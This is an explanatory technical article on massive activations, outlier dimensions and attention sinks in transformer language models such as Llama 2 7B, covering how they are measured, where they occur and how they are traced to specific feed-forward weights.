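# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks in transformers, and what weight magnitudes reveal about them

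## What massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks are

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a piece of text) from the tokens before it. In most such models, a handful of the numbers computed along the way, called massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. The same models often have two related features. Outlier dimensions are positions in the model's internal vectors whose values are large across much of the text, and attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. These features make models harder to compress, and they make it harder to learn what a network computes by inspecting its stored parameters.

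### How a transformer computes

Most of the main studies have measured Llama 2 7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Its tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, using a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers then revise that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

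The vector that the model keeps for each token is the residual stream. No block overwrites it. Each block adds its output to what is already there:

h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here h is the token's vector, F is the block's computation and RMSNorm is a rescaling step. The stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very large value that one block adds will stay in the stream until some later block adds its negative. Each coordinate of the stream is a dimension, which many papers call a "channel" or "feature".

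RMSNorm, short for root-mean-square normalization, divides each entry by the typical size of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned factor, the gain:

RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = gⱼ · xⱼ / √( (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d )

where d is the number of dimensions and gⱼ the gain of dimension j. (In practice a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) The rescaling applies only to the copy that enters the block. The stream itself keeps its size, which is how entries in the thousands can exist in a model full of normalization steps. A matrix multiplication always follows, so one can fold the gain into that matrix, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues do in their formulas. Someone who inspects the raw matrices has to remember to do it, because a modest weight behind a large gain has the effect of a large weight.

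An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each head multiplies a token's normalized vector by three matrices of its own and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v, each with 128 entries. The head then compares the query of token t with the key of every token s up to and including t, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one:

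aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √128) / Σ exp(qₜ·kᵣ / √128), with the sum over all r ≤ t

The head's output for token t is the average of the values vₛ, weighted by these shares. A fourth matrix converts the outputs of all heads back to the size of the residual stream. (Llama also rotates queries and keys according to their position, which the formula leaves out.) The limit r ≤ t is the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself. For every later token, the shares must still add up to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is useful to the head, and many explanations of attention sinks start from that constraint.

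The feed-forward block of Llama-type models is a gated one:

y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

W_gate and W_up each map the 4,096 normalized entries of x to 11,008 intermediate values. SiLU is applied to the W_gate values, ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, and W_down maps the result back to 4,096 dimensions. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the W_gate values control which products are kept and which are nearly zero. When a W_gate value is large and positive, doubling x roughly doubles both factors and so roughly quadruples their product. A single feed-forward block can therefore produce very large values from moderate ones.

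After the last block the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary; softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The usual measure of quality is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token i | tokens before i) )

for a text of T tokens. Lower is better. Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Roughly speaking, its uncertainty about the next token there equals that of a choice among five or six equally likely ones.

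### Weights and activations

All the matrices and gains in these formulas consist of weights, which stay the same for every text once training is over. Activations are the values the model computes from the weights for a particular text. They include the entries of the residual stream, the queries and keys, the attention shares, and the intermediate values of the feed-forward blocks.

Researchers usually study how a model does something by running it and watching the activations. They can also try to read the circuit, the chain of components that carries out a particular computation, from the weights alone. For each of the 11,008 intermediate values in a feed-forward block, the corresponding rows of W_gate and W_up show which input dimensions raise or lower it, and the corresponding column of W_down shows which dimensions it then changes. If someone could follow these rows and columns from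 block to block, their account of the computation would hold for every possible input.

A weight's size alone does not show how much it contributes, because a weight has an effect only through the activation it multiplies. An ordinary weight multiplied by a huge activation contributes far more than a very large weight whose activation stays near zero. Activations depend on the text and on everything upstream in the model, so no single matrix determines them.

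### The three phenomena in Llama 2 7B

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B short sentences and recorded the residual stream in the middle of the network. Each recording held about 40,000 entries, with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the fifth was 157, the tenth 46 and the hundredth 11. The researchers call an entry a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In this model, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the sequence and the first full stop or newline. A text with neither a full stop nor a newline has two massive activations instead of four.

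Dimension 2533 very probably holds the larger value of each pair. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced the largest activations of several models to single weights, which it named super weights, and the one in Llama 2 7B feeds dimension 2533. Over 100 longer sequences, the largest entry averaged about +2,557 and the second largest about −1,507, so dimension 1415 would carry the negative value. The remaining two values, 802 and 477, fit this reading because their ratio is 1.68, close to the 1.69 ratio of the two largest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that dimensions that spike together keep almost fixed proportions, so 802 and 477 appear to come from the same two dimensions at the other token.

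The large values appear suddenly in the feed-forward block of the second layer. Papers number this block in three ways. Sun, Chen and colleagues call it layer 2. Yu and colleagues call it layer 1, because the software address they give for the super weight counts from zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately and call it block 4. The values then stay nearly constant until block 62 of 64 cancels them.

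The first token is special because of its position. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary items in first place, 31,887 of them developed massive activations. Llama 2's tokenizer can also put a beginning-of-sequence marker in front of the text. Plots in *House of Cards* (2024) show that when it does this to a sentence that begins with "Summer", the marker acquires the massive activations, "Summer" loses them, and the first full stop keeps its own.

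RMSNorm makes the value of 2,622 much smaller before the next block uses it. Suppose the two largest values belong to the first token. That token's vector then has a root-mean-square size of about 48, nearly all of it due to those two values. RMSNorm divides by this size, so before the gain is applied, the two values fall to about 55 and 33, and a typical entry of 0.2 falls to 0.004. The resulting vector has two large entries, with the rest close to zero, and it hardly changes from one text to another.

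Attention sinks commonly occur at the tokens that carry massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from the third layer of Llama 2 7B onward, attention goes mostly to the two tokens with massive activations. But sinks don't require massive activations, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues have trained models that have sinks without them.

Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. A massive activation is a single value at one token and in one dimension, while an outlier dimension has raised values at many tokens and in many layers. Those values can be much smaller than a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified outlier dimensions with a criterion from the quantization literature, where they are usually called "outlier features", and its threshold is a magnitude of 6. They found ten in Llama 2 7B, which did not include 1415 or 2533, the dimensions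 where the model's massive activations occur.

Llama 2 7B is fairly typical, though the details vary. In Llama 2 13B only the first token has massive activations, and in Llama 2 70B they can exceed 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have massive activations only when the input includes the beginning-of-sequence token, so measurements made without it would miss them. Attention sinks seem to be even more widespread, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes them as pervasive in transformers that use softmax, for images as well as text.

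### How three lines of research met

In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues reported that a few output dimensions of BERT, an early transformer from Google, take abnormal values. They linked these to outlying weights, and disabling those weights badly damaged the model. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues, working separately on running models with low-precision numbers, found that language models beyond a certain size develop a small set of dimensions with exceptionally large values, which a compressed model has to preserve. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues, who were working on very long streams of text, observed that language models give most of their attention to the first token, and introduced the term "attention sink". Sun, Chen and colleagues connected these findings in 2024 by showing that attention collects on the tokens with massive activations. By April 2026 the field had a survey, *Attention Sink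 in Transformers* (2026), which describes itself as the first comprehensive one.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the outlier features reported in 2022 as the first observed examples of massive activations, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues consider the two distinct. In Llama 2 7B the two occur in entirely different dimensions, which favours the second view. The connection between massive activations and older work on outlying weights seems stronger, at least in Llama 2 13B. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that setting a single normalization weight in that model to zero severely damages its performance. That weight belongs to dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions in which the model has massive activations.

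### Large in the activations, inconspicuous in the weights

A massive activation, such as a value of 2,600 in the residual stream, must come from the weights, because the stream contains only embeddings and the outputs of blocks with fixed matrices. Llama 2 7B can no longer predict text when its four massive activations are set to zero. One might therefore expect the weights that produce them to stand out.

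Sorting weights by size often fails to find super weights. In the original Llama 7B, Yu and colleagues found that the super weight is not the largest weight, and that removing 7,000 other very large weights does little harm. They located the super weight by running the model on one prompt and looking for spikes in the activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the removal test on more models and also concluded that high magnitude is not enough to identify a super weight.

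Other evidence does link massive activations to extreme weights. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) documents abnormally large weights in Llama 2 7B alongside the large activations and attention scores. Sun, Canziani and colleagues combined the three matrices of each feed-forward block into one number per output dimension, and in Llama 2 7B this number is exceptionally large for exactly the dimensions that spike. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, scanned the weights attached to all 2,048 input dimensions of one feed-forward block in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The dimension that switches on massive activations in that model was the most extreme on their measure.

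These last two results show that combining weights in the right way can reveal the extreme values. But both teams had already looked at the activations and knew which block to examine. It is less clear why such large and necessary values can be hard to see in the weights, and how far that remains true for someone who has never run the model.

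## Finding extreme values and telling the kinds apart

Before tracing a massive activation to its weights, one has to run the model to find the activation's token, dimension and layer. One feeds the model some text, stores the residual stream after each block, and lists the largest magnitudes in each stored array, with their tokens and dimensions, next to the median. One also stores the attention shares and checks which tokens receive the most attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran several models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and tracked the three largest magnitudes and the median from layer to layer.

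It is better to store the stream itself than the normalized copy that each block works on, because a search of that copy can miss massive activations altogether. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that after RMSNorm, before the gain is applied, no entry can exceed √d, where d is the number of dimensions. In Llama 2 7B that limit is 64, which is below the usual threshold of 100. Recording the stream after each block, instead of after each layer, also shows which of a layer's two blocks introduced a value.

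### Massive activations

Written out for an entry x of the residual stream, the criterion of Sun, Chen and colleagues has two conditions:

|x| > 100, and |x| is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer

The median covers all tokens and dimensions at that layer. The researchers call the definition loose, and their measurements show where it is loose. The table gives the five largest magnitudes in three models, with each value's multiple of the median in brackets. Mixtral 8x7B is an open model from the French company Mistral.

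| Rank | Llama 2 7B (median 0.2) | Llama 2 13B (median 0.4) | Mixtral 8x7B (median 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,622 (13,000) | 1,264 (3,200) | 7,100 (24,000) |
| 2 | 1,547 (7,700) | 781 (2,000) | 5,296 (18,000) |
| 3 | 802 (4,000) | 51 (130) | 1,014.5 (3,400) |
| 4 | 477 (2,400) | 50.5 (130) | 468 (1,600) |
| 5 | 157 (780) | 47 (120) | 303 (1,000) |

The cutoff is clear in Llama 2 13B, where the third value is only about a fifteenth of the second. It is less clear in Llama 2 7B, where the fifth value passes the first condition and is roughly 780 times the median, which could arguably count as "about 1,000". The median is rounded to one digit, so the true multiple could be anywhere between about 630 and 1,050. Sun, Chen and colleagues count four massive activations in this model, and the better reason to stop at four is that these values occur in just two dimensions and at just two tokens.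 Mixtral has no obvious gap, and its fifth value is almost exactly at the cutoff.

### Outlier dimensions

The standard criterion for outlier dimensions comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which studied why large models lose accuracy when they run on 8-bit numbers. A dimension qualifies if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens.

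Dettmers and colleagues chose the threshold of 6.0 because perplexity stopped getting worse once they handled every dimension with values that large at higher precision. They then set the other two thresholds so that the criterion would pick out exactly one dimension in their smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. The next most common outlier in that model appeared in only one layer, so the cutoff was a natural one there, but there is no strong reason to expect the same numbers to suit a model from a different family.

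The criterion finds values very different from massive activations. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlying values in a text of 2,048 tokens. These values were all in six dimensions and affected about 75% of token positions. They were up to 20 times larger than the values in other dimensions, rather than thousands of times larger.

Sun, Chen and colleagues applied nearly the same rule to Llama 2. They ran 100 sequences and counted a dimension as an outlier if, in over 90 of them, its magnitude passed 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens. The 13B model has 25 outlier dimensions and the 7B model has ten. None of these dimensions has massive activations.

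The definitions explain part of that result. Two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 make up about 0.05% of it, so a dimension that is large only at those tokens falls far short of the 6% requirement. The measurement also shows that dimensions 1415 and 2533 of Llama 2 7B are rarely large at other tokens. The criterion separates the two kinds only if the text is long. In a text of 33 tokens or fewer, two tokens make up more than 6%, and since massive activations persist through most layers, both dimensions would count as outlier dimensions.

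The two teams may also have measured different things. Dettmers and colleagues focused on the inputs to matrix multiplications, which in most current models are normalized copies of the residual stream, while Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the residual stream itself unless they stated otherwise. Before the gain is applied, a value of 6 in a normalized vector is about six times the vector's root-mean-square size. In the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, 6 is thirty times the median. Counts from the two papers are therefore probably not comparable.

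### Attention sinks

To measure attention sinks, one needs a rule for how much attention is a lot. The usual one comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). The first step is to average, within one head, the attention that token s receives from itself and every later token:

αₛ = (1 / (T − s + 1)) · Σ aₜₛ, with the sum over t = s, …, T

Here T is the length of the text and aₜₛ is the share of attention that token t gives to token s. The sink score of token s is then the fraction of heads, over all layers, in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

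Sink(s) = (1/L) Σ_layers (1/H) Σ_heads 1[αₛ > ε]

L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Most studies report the score for the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this measure the "sink ratio", and in a 7B model they trained themselves, 46.0% of heads met the condition.

A common threshold is 0.3, which *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses in a version of the score for Mamba, a kind of model without ordinary attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* says there is no principled way to find the best threshold. But the choice doesn't seem to matter much for comparisons, because *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main experiments with thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and found the same trends each time.

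The length of the text matters more. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* recommends using a fixed length, for example 64 tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, the first token gets a share of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third, and so on. In a text of 64 tokens these shares average 0.07, far below the threshold. In a text of nine tokens they average 0.31, so a head with no preference for the first token would count as a sink head.

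### Where massive activations occur

In ordinary transformers, the values typically rise suddenly, stay level for many layers and fall late, as they do in Llama 2 7B, but the rise can come later than layer 2. In Llama 2 13B it comes in layer 4. *House of Cards* reports that the values originate in layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B and in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B.

The plateau is flat because the blocks between the rise and the fall add little to the spike dimensions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these additions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations already there. The same entries therefore remain the largest through most of the middle layers, and a researcher can find them by examining any one of those layers. In Llama 2 7B, one block produces the rise and another produces the fall, but in other models these changes are sometimes spread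 over more blocks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks, and Qwen2.5 14B has four step-down blocks.

Massive activations stay in the same few dimensions whatever the text, but the tokens differ from model to model. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three classes:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The starting token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The starting token and the first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
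| The starting token, punctuation or newlines, and some words with little meaning | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

The starting token appears in every class, perhaps because it can attend only to itself, so the model processes it in much the same way in any text. The words in the last class include "and", "from" and "of". A numeral such as "2" can also qualify, but only in certain contexts, such as dates. In Mixtral, most of the affected tokens come early in a long text. Model size doesn't predict the class in any simple way, since the three Llama 2 models fall into three different classes and the middle-sized one has the simplest pattern.

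### Models that mix linear and full attention

The long plateau belongs to models in which every layer has full softmax attention, and a growing number of models are built differently. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size, the matrix S, and updates it at each token:

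Sₜ = Fₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀ vₜ, with output qₜ Sₜ

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value as row vectors, and Fₜ controls how much of the old summary is kept. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use linear attention or something similar in most layers and full attention in the rest.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined hybrids with five kinds of linear attention, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In these models the token with the largest value changes more often from layer to layer, so a list of top magnitudes can mix values from different tokens. The researchers instead picked the token that received the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all heads and full-attention layers, and followed its largest magnitude through the network. This gives a continuous record for one token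 but misses any massive activation at a token that isn't a sink.

With one full-attention layer in every twelve, the plateau breaks up into separate spikes. Across 500 texts, the tracked token's largest value in each run of linear layers came immediately before the full-attention layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases, compared with about one in eleven by chance. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because values that grew steadily with depth would also peak in the last layer of each run. The drop after each peak is better evidence. Su and colleagues measured how large the values remained between two spikes, as a percentage of the smaller spike. In the 1.3B model with Gated DeltaNet, one of the five kinds of linear attention, this was 18.4% with full attention in every twelfth layer, 26.6% in every sixth and 77.8% in every third. As full attention becomes more frequent, the spikes merge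 into something like the plateau of an ordinary transformer.

The team also trained models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the spike moved with the layer each time. This is the strongest part of the study because it rules out the possibility that spikes simply occur at a certain depth. In one 1.3B model, the researchers followed a single entry through the whole cycle, which took two layers. Layer 11 wrote the large value, the token became a sink in the full attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then added a value of opposite sign that cancelled most of the original. In Llama 2 7B, the same cycle happens once and spans nearly all the layers.

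Twelve public hybrid models, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, follow the same pattern. The positions of the spikes are stable across texts and related models, but their heights vary a lot. Su and colleagues compare values within a model and don't apply the thresholds of 100 and 1,000 times the median, so their results are stronger evidence for the shape of the pattern than for every spike qualifying as a massive activation.

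The spikes affect the models' accuracy. Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest entries to zero before each full-attention layer in six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on tests of finding information in a long text, dropping from 36.9% to 4.3% on one of them. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. Setting four random entries to zero in two of the models had almost no effect. Keeping the spikes high between full-attention layers raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining. The gain is modest, and the method first needs a normal run of the model to supply the values.

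### How detection goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to overlook the beginning-of-sequence marker, which can change where massive activations appear. *House of Cards* tested Mistral 7B on a short sentence without the marker and found massive activations at the first full stop but none at the first word. When the researchers put the marker at the start, the massive activations appeared there instead of at the full stop. When they put it somewhere after the full stop, massive activations appeared at both. Llama 3 8B produces massive activations at the marker wherever it is placed, but Llama 2 7B does not produce them at a marker placed after the first full stop.

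The Mistral result contradicts Sun, Chen and colleagues, who list the starting token among that model's spike tokens. They worked mainly with long texts, while *House of Cards* used one short sentence. This may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have settled the question. A report of spike tokens is hard to interpret unless it states whether the marker was present.

Whether a sink appears at the first token can also depend on the input text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first-token sink disappears in Mistral and Llama models when the input consists of repeated tokens. Outside language models, the strongest sink may not be at the first position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time.

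Averaging over tokens can also hide a massive activation. If dimension 2533 of Llama 2 7B holds 2,622 at one token and 802 at another in a text of 4,096 tokens, those two values add only 0.84 to the dimension's average magnitude. An outlier dimension with values of 6 at three quarters of the tokens would average at least 4.5 and look far more extreme. A median over tokens would hide the massive activation completely, so the search has to use the maximum. The maxima from many texts can then be averaged, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did, without hiding the massive activation.

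A threshold that finds outlier dimensions in one family of models can find none in another. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and varied the training settings of the 6B ones. The threshold of 6.0 found no outlier dimensions in any of the 6B variants or any of the fully trained models. The researchers then followed the original procedure, lowering the threshold until it picked out one dimension in their smallest model. This gave a threshold of 4.2, which still found no outlier dimensions in most variants.

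Ahmadian and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts to each token, counting values more than four standard deviations above the mean. This method found outlier dimensions, but the counts poorly predicted how much accuracy a model loses when its numbers are stored with fewer bits. Two variants had two outlier dimensions each, yet one lost 0.09% and the other 1.36%. The counts still had some predictive value, since both methods flagged the variant with the largest loss, 1.73%.

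A count of zero doesn't show whether a model has massive activations, because the criterion ignores anything that happens at only one or two tokens. The zeros could mean that Ahmadian and colleagues had found training settings that prevent outliers, which was their aim, but they concluded that a threshold of 6.0 was too high for their models.

Papers number layers differently, so someone who detects an extreme value correctly can still look up the wrong weight matrix. Halving a block number from Sun, Canziani and colleagues and rounding up gives the layer number, and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks. The step-down block of Llama 2 7B, number 62, is therefore the feed-forward block of layer 31. This agrees with Sun, Chen and colleagues, who record the stream after each complete layer and see the plateau last until layer 30. Software that counts layers from zero stores the step-down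 block's weights under layer 30.

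## Tracing a massive activation back to the weights that produce it

Searching the residual stream gives the token, dimension and layer of a massive activation. To trace it to the weights, one finds the block that writes the value, splits that block's output into the contributions of its intermediate values, and looks up the weights attached to the largest contributions. In Llama 2 7B, this narrows the search from 64 blocks to one, and from that block's 11,008 intermediate values to two.

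### Finding the block

A massive activation comes from the block whose own output contains it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded block outputs separately from the residual stream. They call a block that produces massive activations a step-up block and one that cancels them a step-down block. In the table, even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks and odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks.

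| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block. *House of Cards* places block 4 of Llama 2 7B in layer 2, while Mao and colleagues place it in block 1 because they count whole layers from zero.

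Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, looked for the layer where the values jump in ten models. Their result for Qwen3 8B, layer 7, agrees with block 14 in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned one, but Mao and colleagues found the jump in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.1 8B. Given this discrepancy, it seems safest to check the block outputs directly before looking up any weights.

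### Finding the intermediate values

*House of Cards* followed the beginning-of-sequence token through the first three layers of Llama 3 8B and recorded the result of each operation. The extreme values first appeared in the output of layer 2's feed-forward block. They were already present in that block's intermediate values, before multiplication by W_down.

The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its intermediate values zⱼ, which this section also calls units:

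y = Σⱼ zⱼ · (column j of W_down)

A single very large zⱼ therefore adds column j of W_down, multiplied by zⱼ, to the residual stream. If that column has large entries in two dimensions, both dimensions spike together, and the ratio of the spikes is the ratio of the two weights.

*House of Cards* defines massive weights as the rows of W_gate and W_up that produce the largest intermediate values. In Llama 2 7B, the top five units are 7890, 10411, 1192, 8731 and 5843, and the chat version has the same five in the same order. Mao and colleagues also found 7890 and 10411 with a different method, which ranks units by a coefficient computed from the weights and keeps those whose columns resemble the actual output. The two studies also agree on units 2427 and 198, which lead the list for Llama 3 8B in *House of Cards* and which Mao and colleagues found in DeepSeek's model. This agreement makes it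 unlikely that either method picked out the units by accident.

Most of the block's contribution to accuracy seems to come from very few units. When *House of Cards* set all rows of W_gate and W_up in this layer to zero except those of the top unit, Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters lost little accuracy. The super weight that Yu and colleagues identified in Llama 2 7B is in the same block's W_down, in the row that writes to dimension 2533, so it presumably belongs to one of the two leading units.

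Each layer of Mixtral 8x7B has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to two of them, so tracing the activation also requires identifying the relevant expert. In layer 2, the router gives expert 4 a far higher probability than the others for the beginning-of-sequence marker, so that expert's matrices are the ones to examine.

### The quadratic amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how these intermediate values become so large. Let x be the normalized vector that enters the step-up block, let wᵢ and uᵢ be row i of W_gate and of W_up, and let Dₖᵢ be the weight in W_down that carries unit i to dimension k. Then the block's output in dimension k is

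yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · SiLU(wᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x)

The researchers ran Llama 2 7B on 1,024 sentences from C4, a collection of web text, and compared the W_gate values before and after SiLU. At spike tokens, SiLU changed little about the direction or length of this list of values. If one treats SiLU as leaving its input unchanged, the output becomes

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, with Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ wᵢuᵢᵀ

The matrix Uₖ combines all the weights in the block that affect dimension k. Replacing it with its symmetric version, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2, gives the same output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions s₁, s₂, … (its eigenvectors), each with a strength λ (its eigenvalue), and the output is a weighted sum of squares:

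yₖ ≈ xᵀSₖx = Σₘ λₘ (sₘ·x)²

For spike dimensions, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term dominates. Once the gains are folded into the weights, RMSNorm gives x a fixed length of √d. If θ is the angle between x and the dominant eigenvector s, then s·x = √d cos θ, and so

yₖ ≈ λ (s·x)² = λ · d · cos²θ

The paper prints the last expression as λ√d cos θ, but it should be λd cos²θ, because the square in the previous step applies to both √d and the cosine. To produce a value of 2,622 in Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, λ must be at least 0.64 under the corrected formula and at least 41 under the printed one.

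The corrected formula also shows why "amplifier" is a good name. A vector in a random direction produces an output of about λ, because its cos²θ averages 1/d, while a vector exactly along s produces d = 4,096 times as much.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spike dimensions all share nearly the same s. A token that aligns with s therefore spikes in all of them, and the ratios between the spikes equal the ratios between the eigenvalues. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest entries have opposite signs and differ in magnitude by a factor of about 1.7, so the same should be true of their eigenvalues.

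The weights themselves suggest why s is shared. For spike dimensions, W_down has unusually large entries at certain units, and the W_gate and W_up rows of those units are nearly parallel. A single unit adds Dₖᵢ(wᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢwᵢᵀ)/2 to Sₖ, and the two nonzero eigenvalues of that matrix are

Dₖᵢ (wᵢ·uᵢ ± |wᵢ||uᵢ|) / 2

When the two rows point the same way, one eigenvalue is Dₖᵢ|wᵢ||uᵢ| and the other is zero. The eigenvector with the nonzero eigenvalue points along wᵢ, which is the same for every k, so all the dimensions this unit writes to have the same trigger direction.

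The size of Uₖ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is exceptionally large for the spike dimensions, and only in step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 stand out, which again match the spikes in the activations.

The quadratic form helps to explain existing models, but massive activations don't depend on it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with four designs for the feed-forward block:

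| Design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gated block, as in Llama | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Two matrices with GELU between them | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| One linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 10.8 |

A GELU block uses a function similar to SiLU but doesn't multiply two lists of values together, so its output grows roughly in proportion to its input. Its spike was still nearly as large as the gated block's. The linear and attention-only models built up smaller spikes over several layers. The ability to write a large fixed vector when the input points in a certain direction seems to matter more than the squaring.

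### Why the first token spikes

The amplifier only acts on a token whose vector points along s, so something earlier in the model must turn the first token in that direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention share is 1 in every head, whatever its query and key. The output of an attention block for that token is then

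Σ_heads W_O W_V x₁

where x₁ is the token's normalized vector, W_V is the head's value matrix and W_O is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head. This is one fixed matrix multiplied by x₁, and the matrix is the same for every text. According to the researchers, it consistently moves the first token's vector towards s.

The first token receives no information from other tokens, so its activations depend only on which token it is. The team's vocabulary test therefore covers every possible case, and all but 113 of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary items spiked in first position. Across seven models, the share of items that developed massive activations ranged from 98.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B to 99.9% in Qwen3 8B and 14B. The exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings have stayed close to their initial values. Items that spike in first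 position rarely spike at later positions.

This test shows that position matters far more than meaning, but it doesn't show that the linear map is responsible. In Llama 2 7B, two attention blocks and a nonlinear feed-forward block come before the step-up block, and any of them could contribute.

Better evidence comes from texts that repeat one word. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models often fail when asked to repeat a word many times. In the first attention layer, identical tokens have identical value vectors, so averaging them gives the same vector. A token in a long run of copies therefore receives almost what it would if it attended only to itself. The researchers proved that, as the run grows, the representation of its last token approaches that of the same token on its own. They also tested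 the first attention layer of Llama 2 with four words, each repeated 500 times after a short prefix, and found the expected convergence.

The repeated tokens developed very long vectors, as the beginning-of-sequence marker did. Yona and colleagues then zeroed the feed-forward units that contributed most to the marker's vector, which shortened the vectors of both the marker and the repeated tokens. The long vectors therefore seem to arise when attention returns a token's own value vector, which usually happens because the token is first in the text. This may also explain the earlier finding that the first-token sink disappears in texts made of repeated tokens, since many tokens would then be in the same state as the first.

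Yona and colleagues found that in Llama 2, the W_gate value of unit 912 in the first layer's feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from all others. The nonlinear block before the step-up block may therefore help mark the first token, so the full explanation probably involves more than one linear map. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the first-token sink to a two-block circuit and likewise concluded that it arises from causal attention alone, regardless of the token's meaning.

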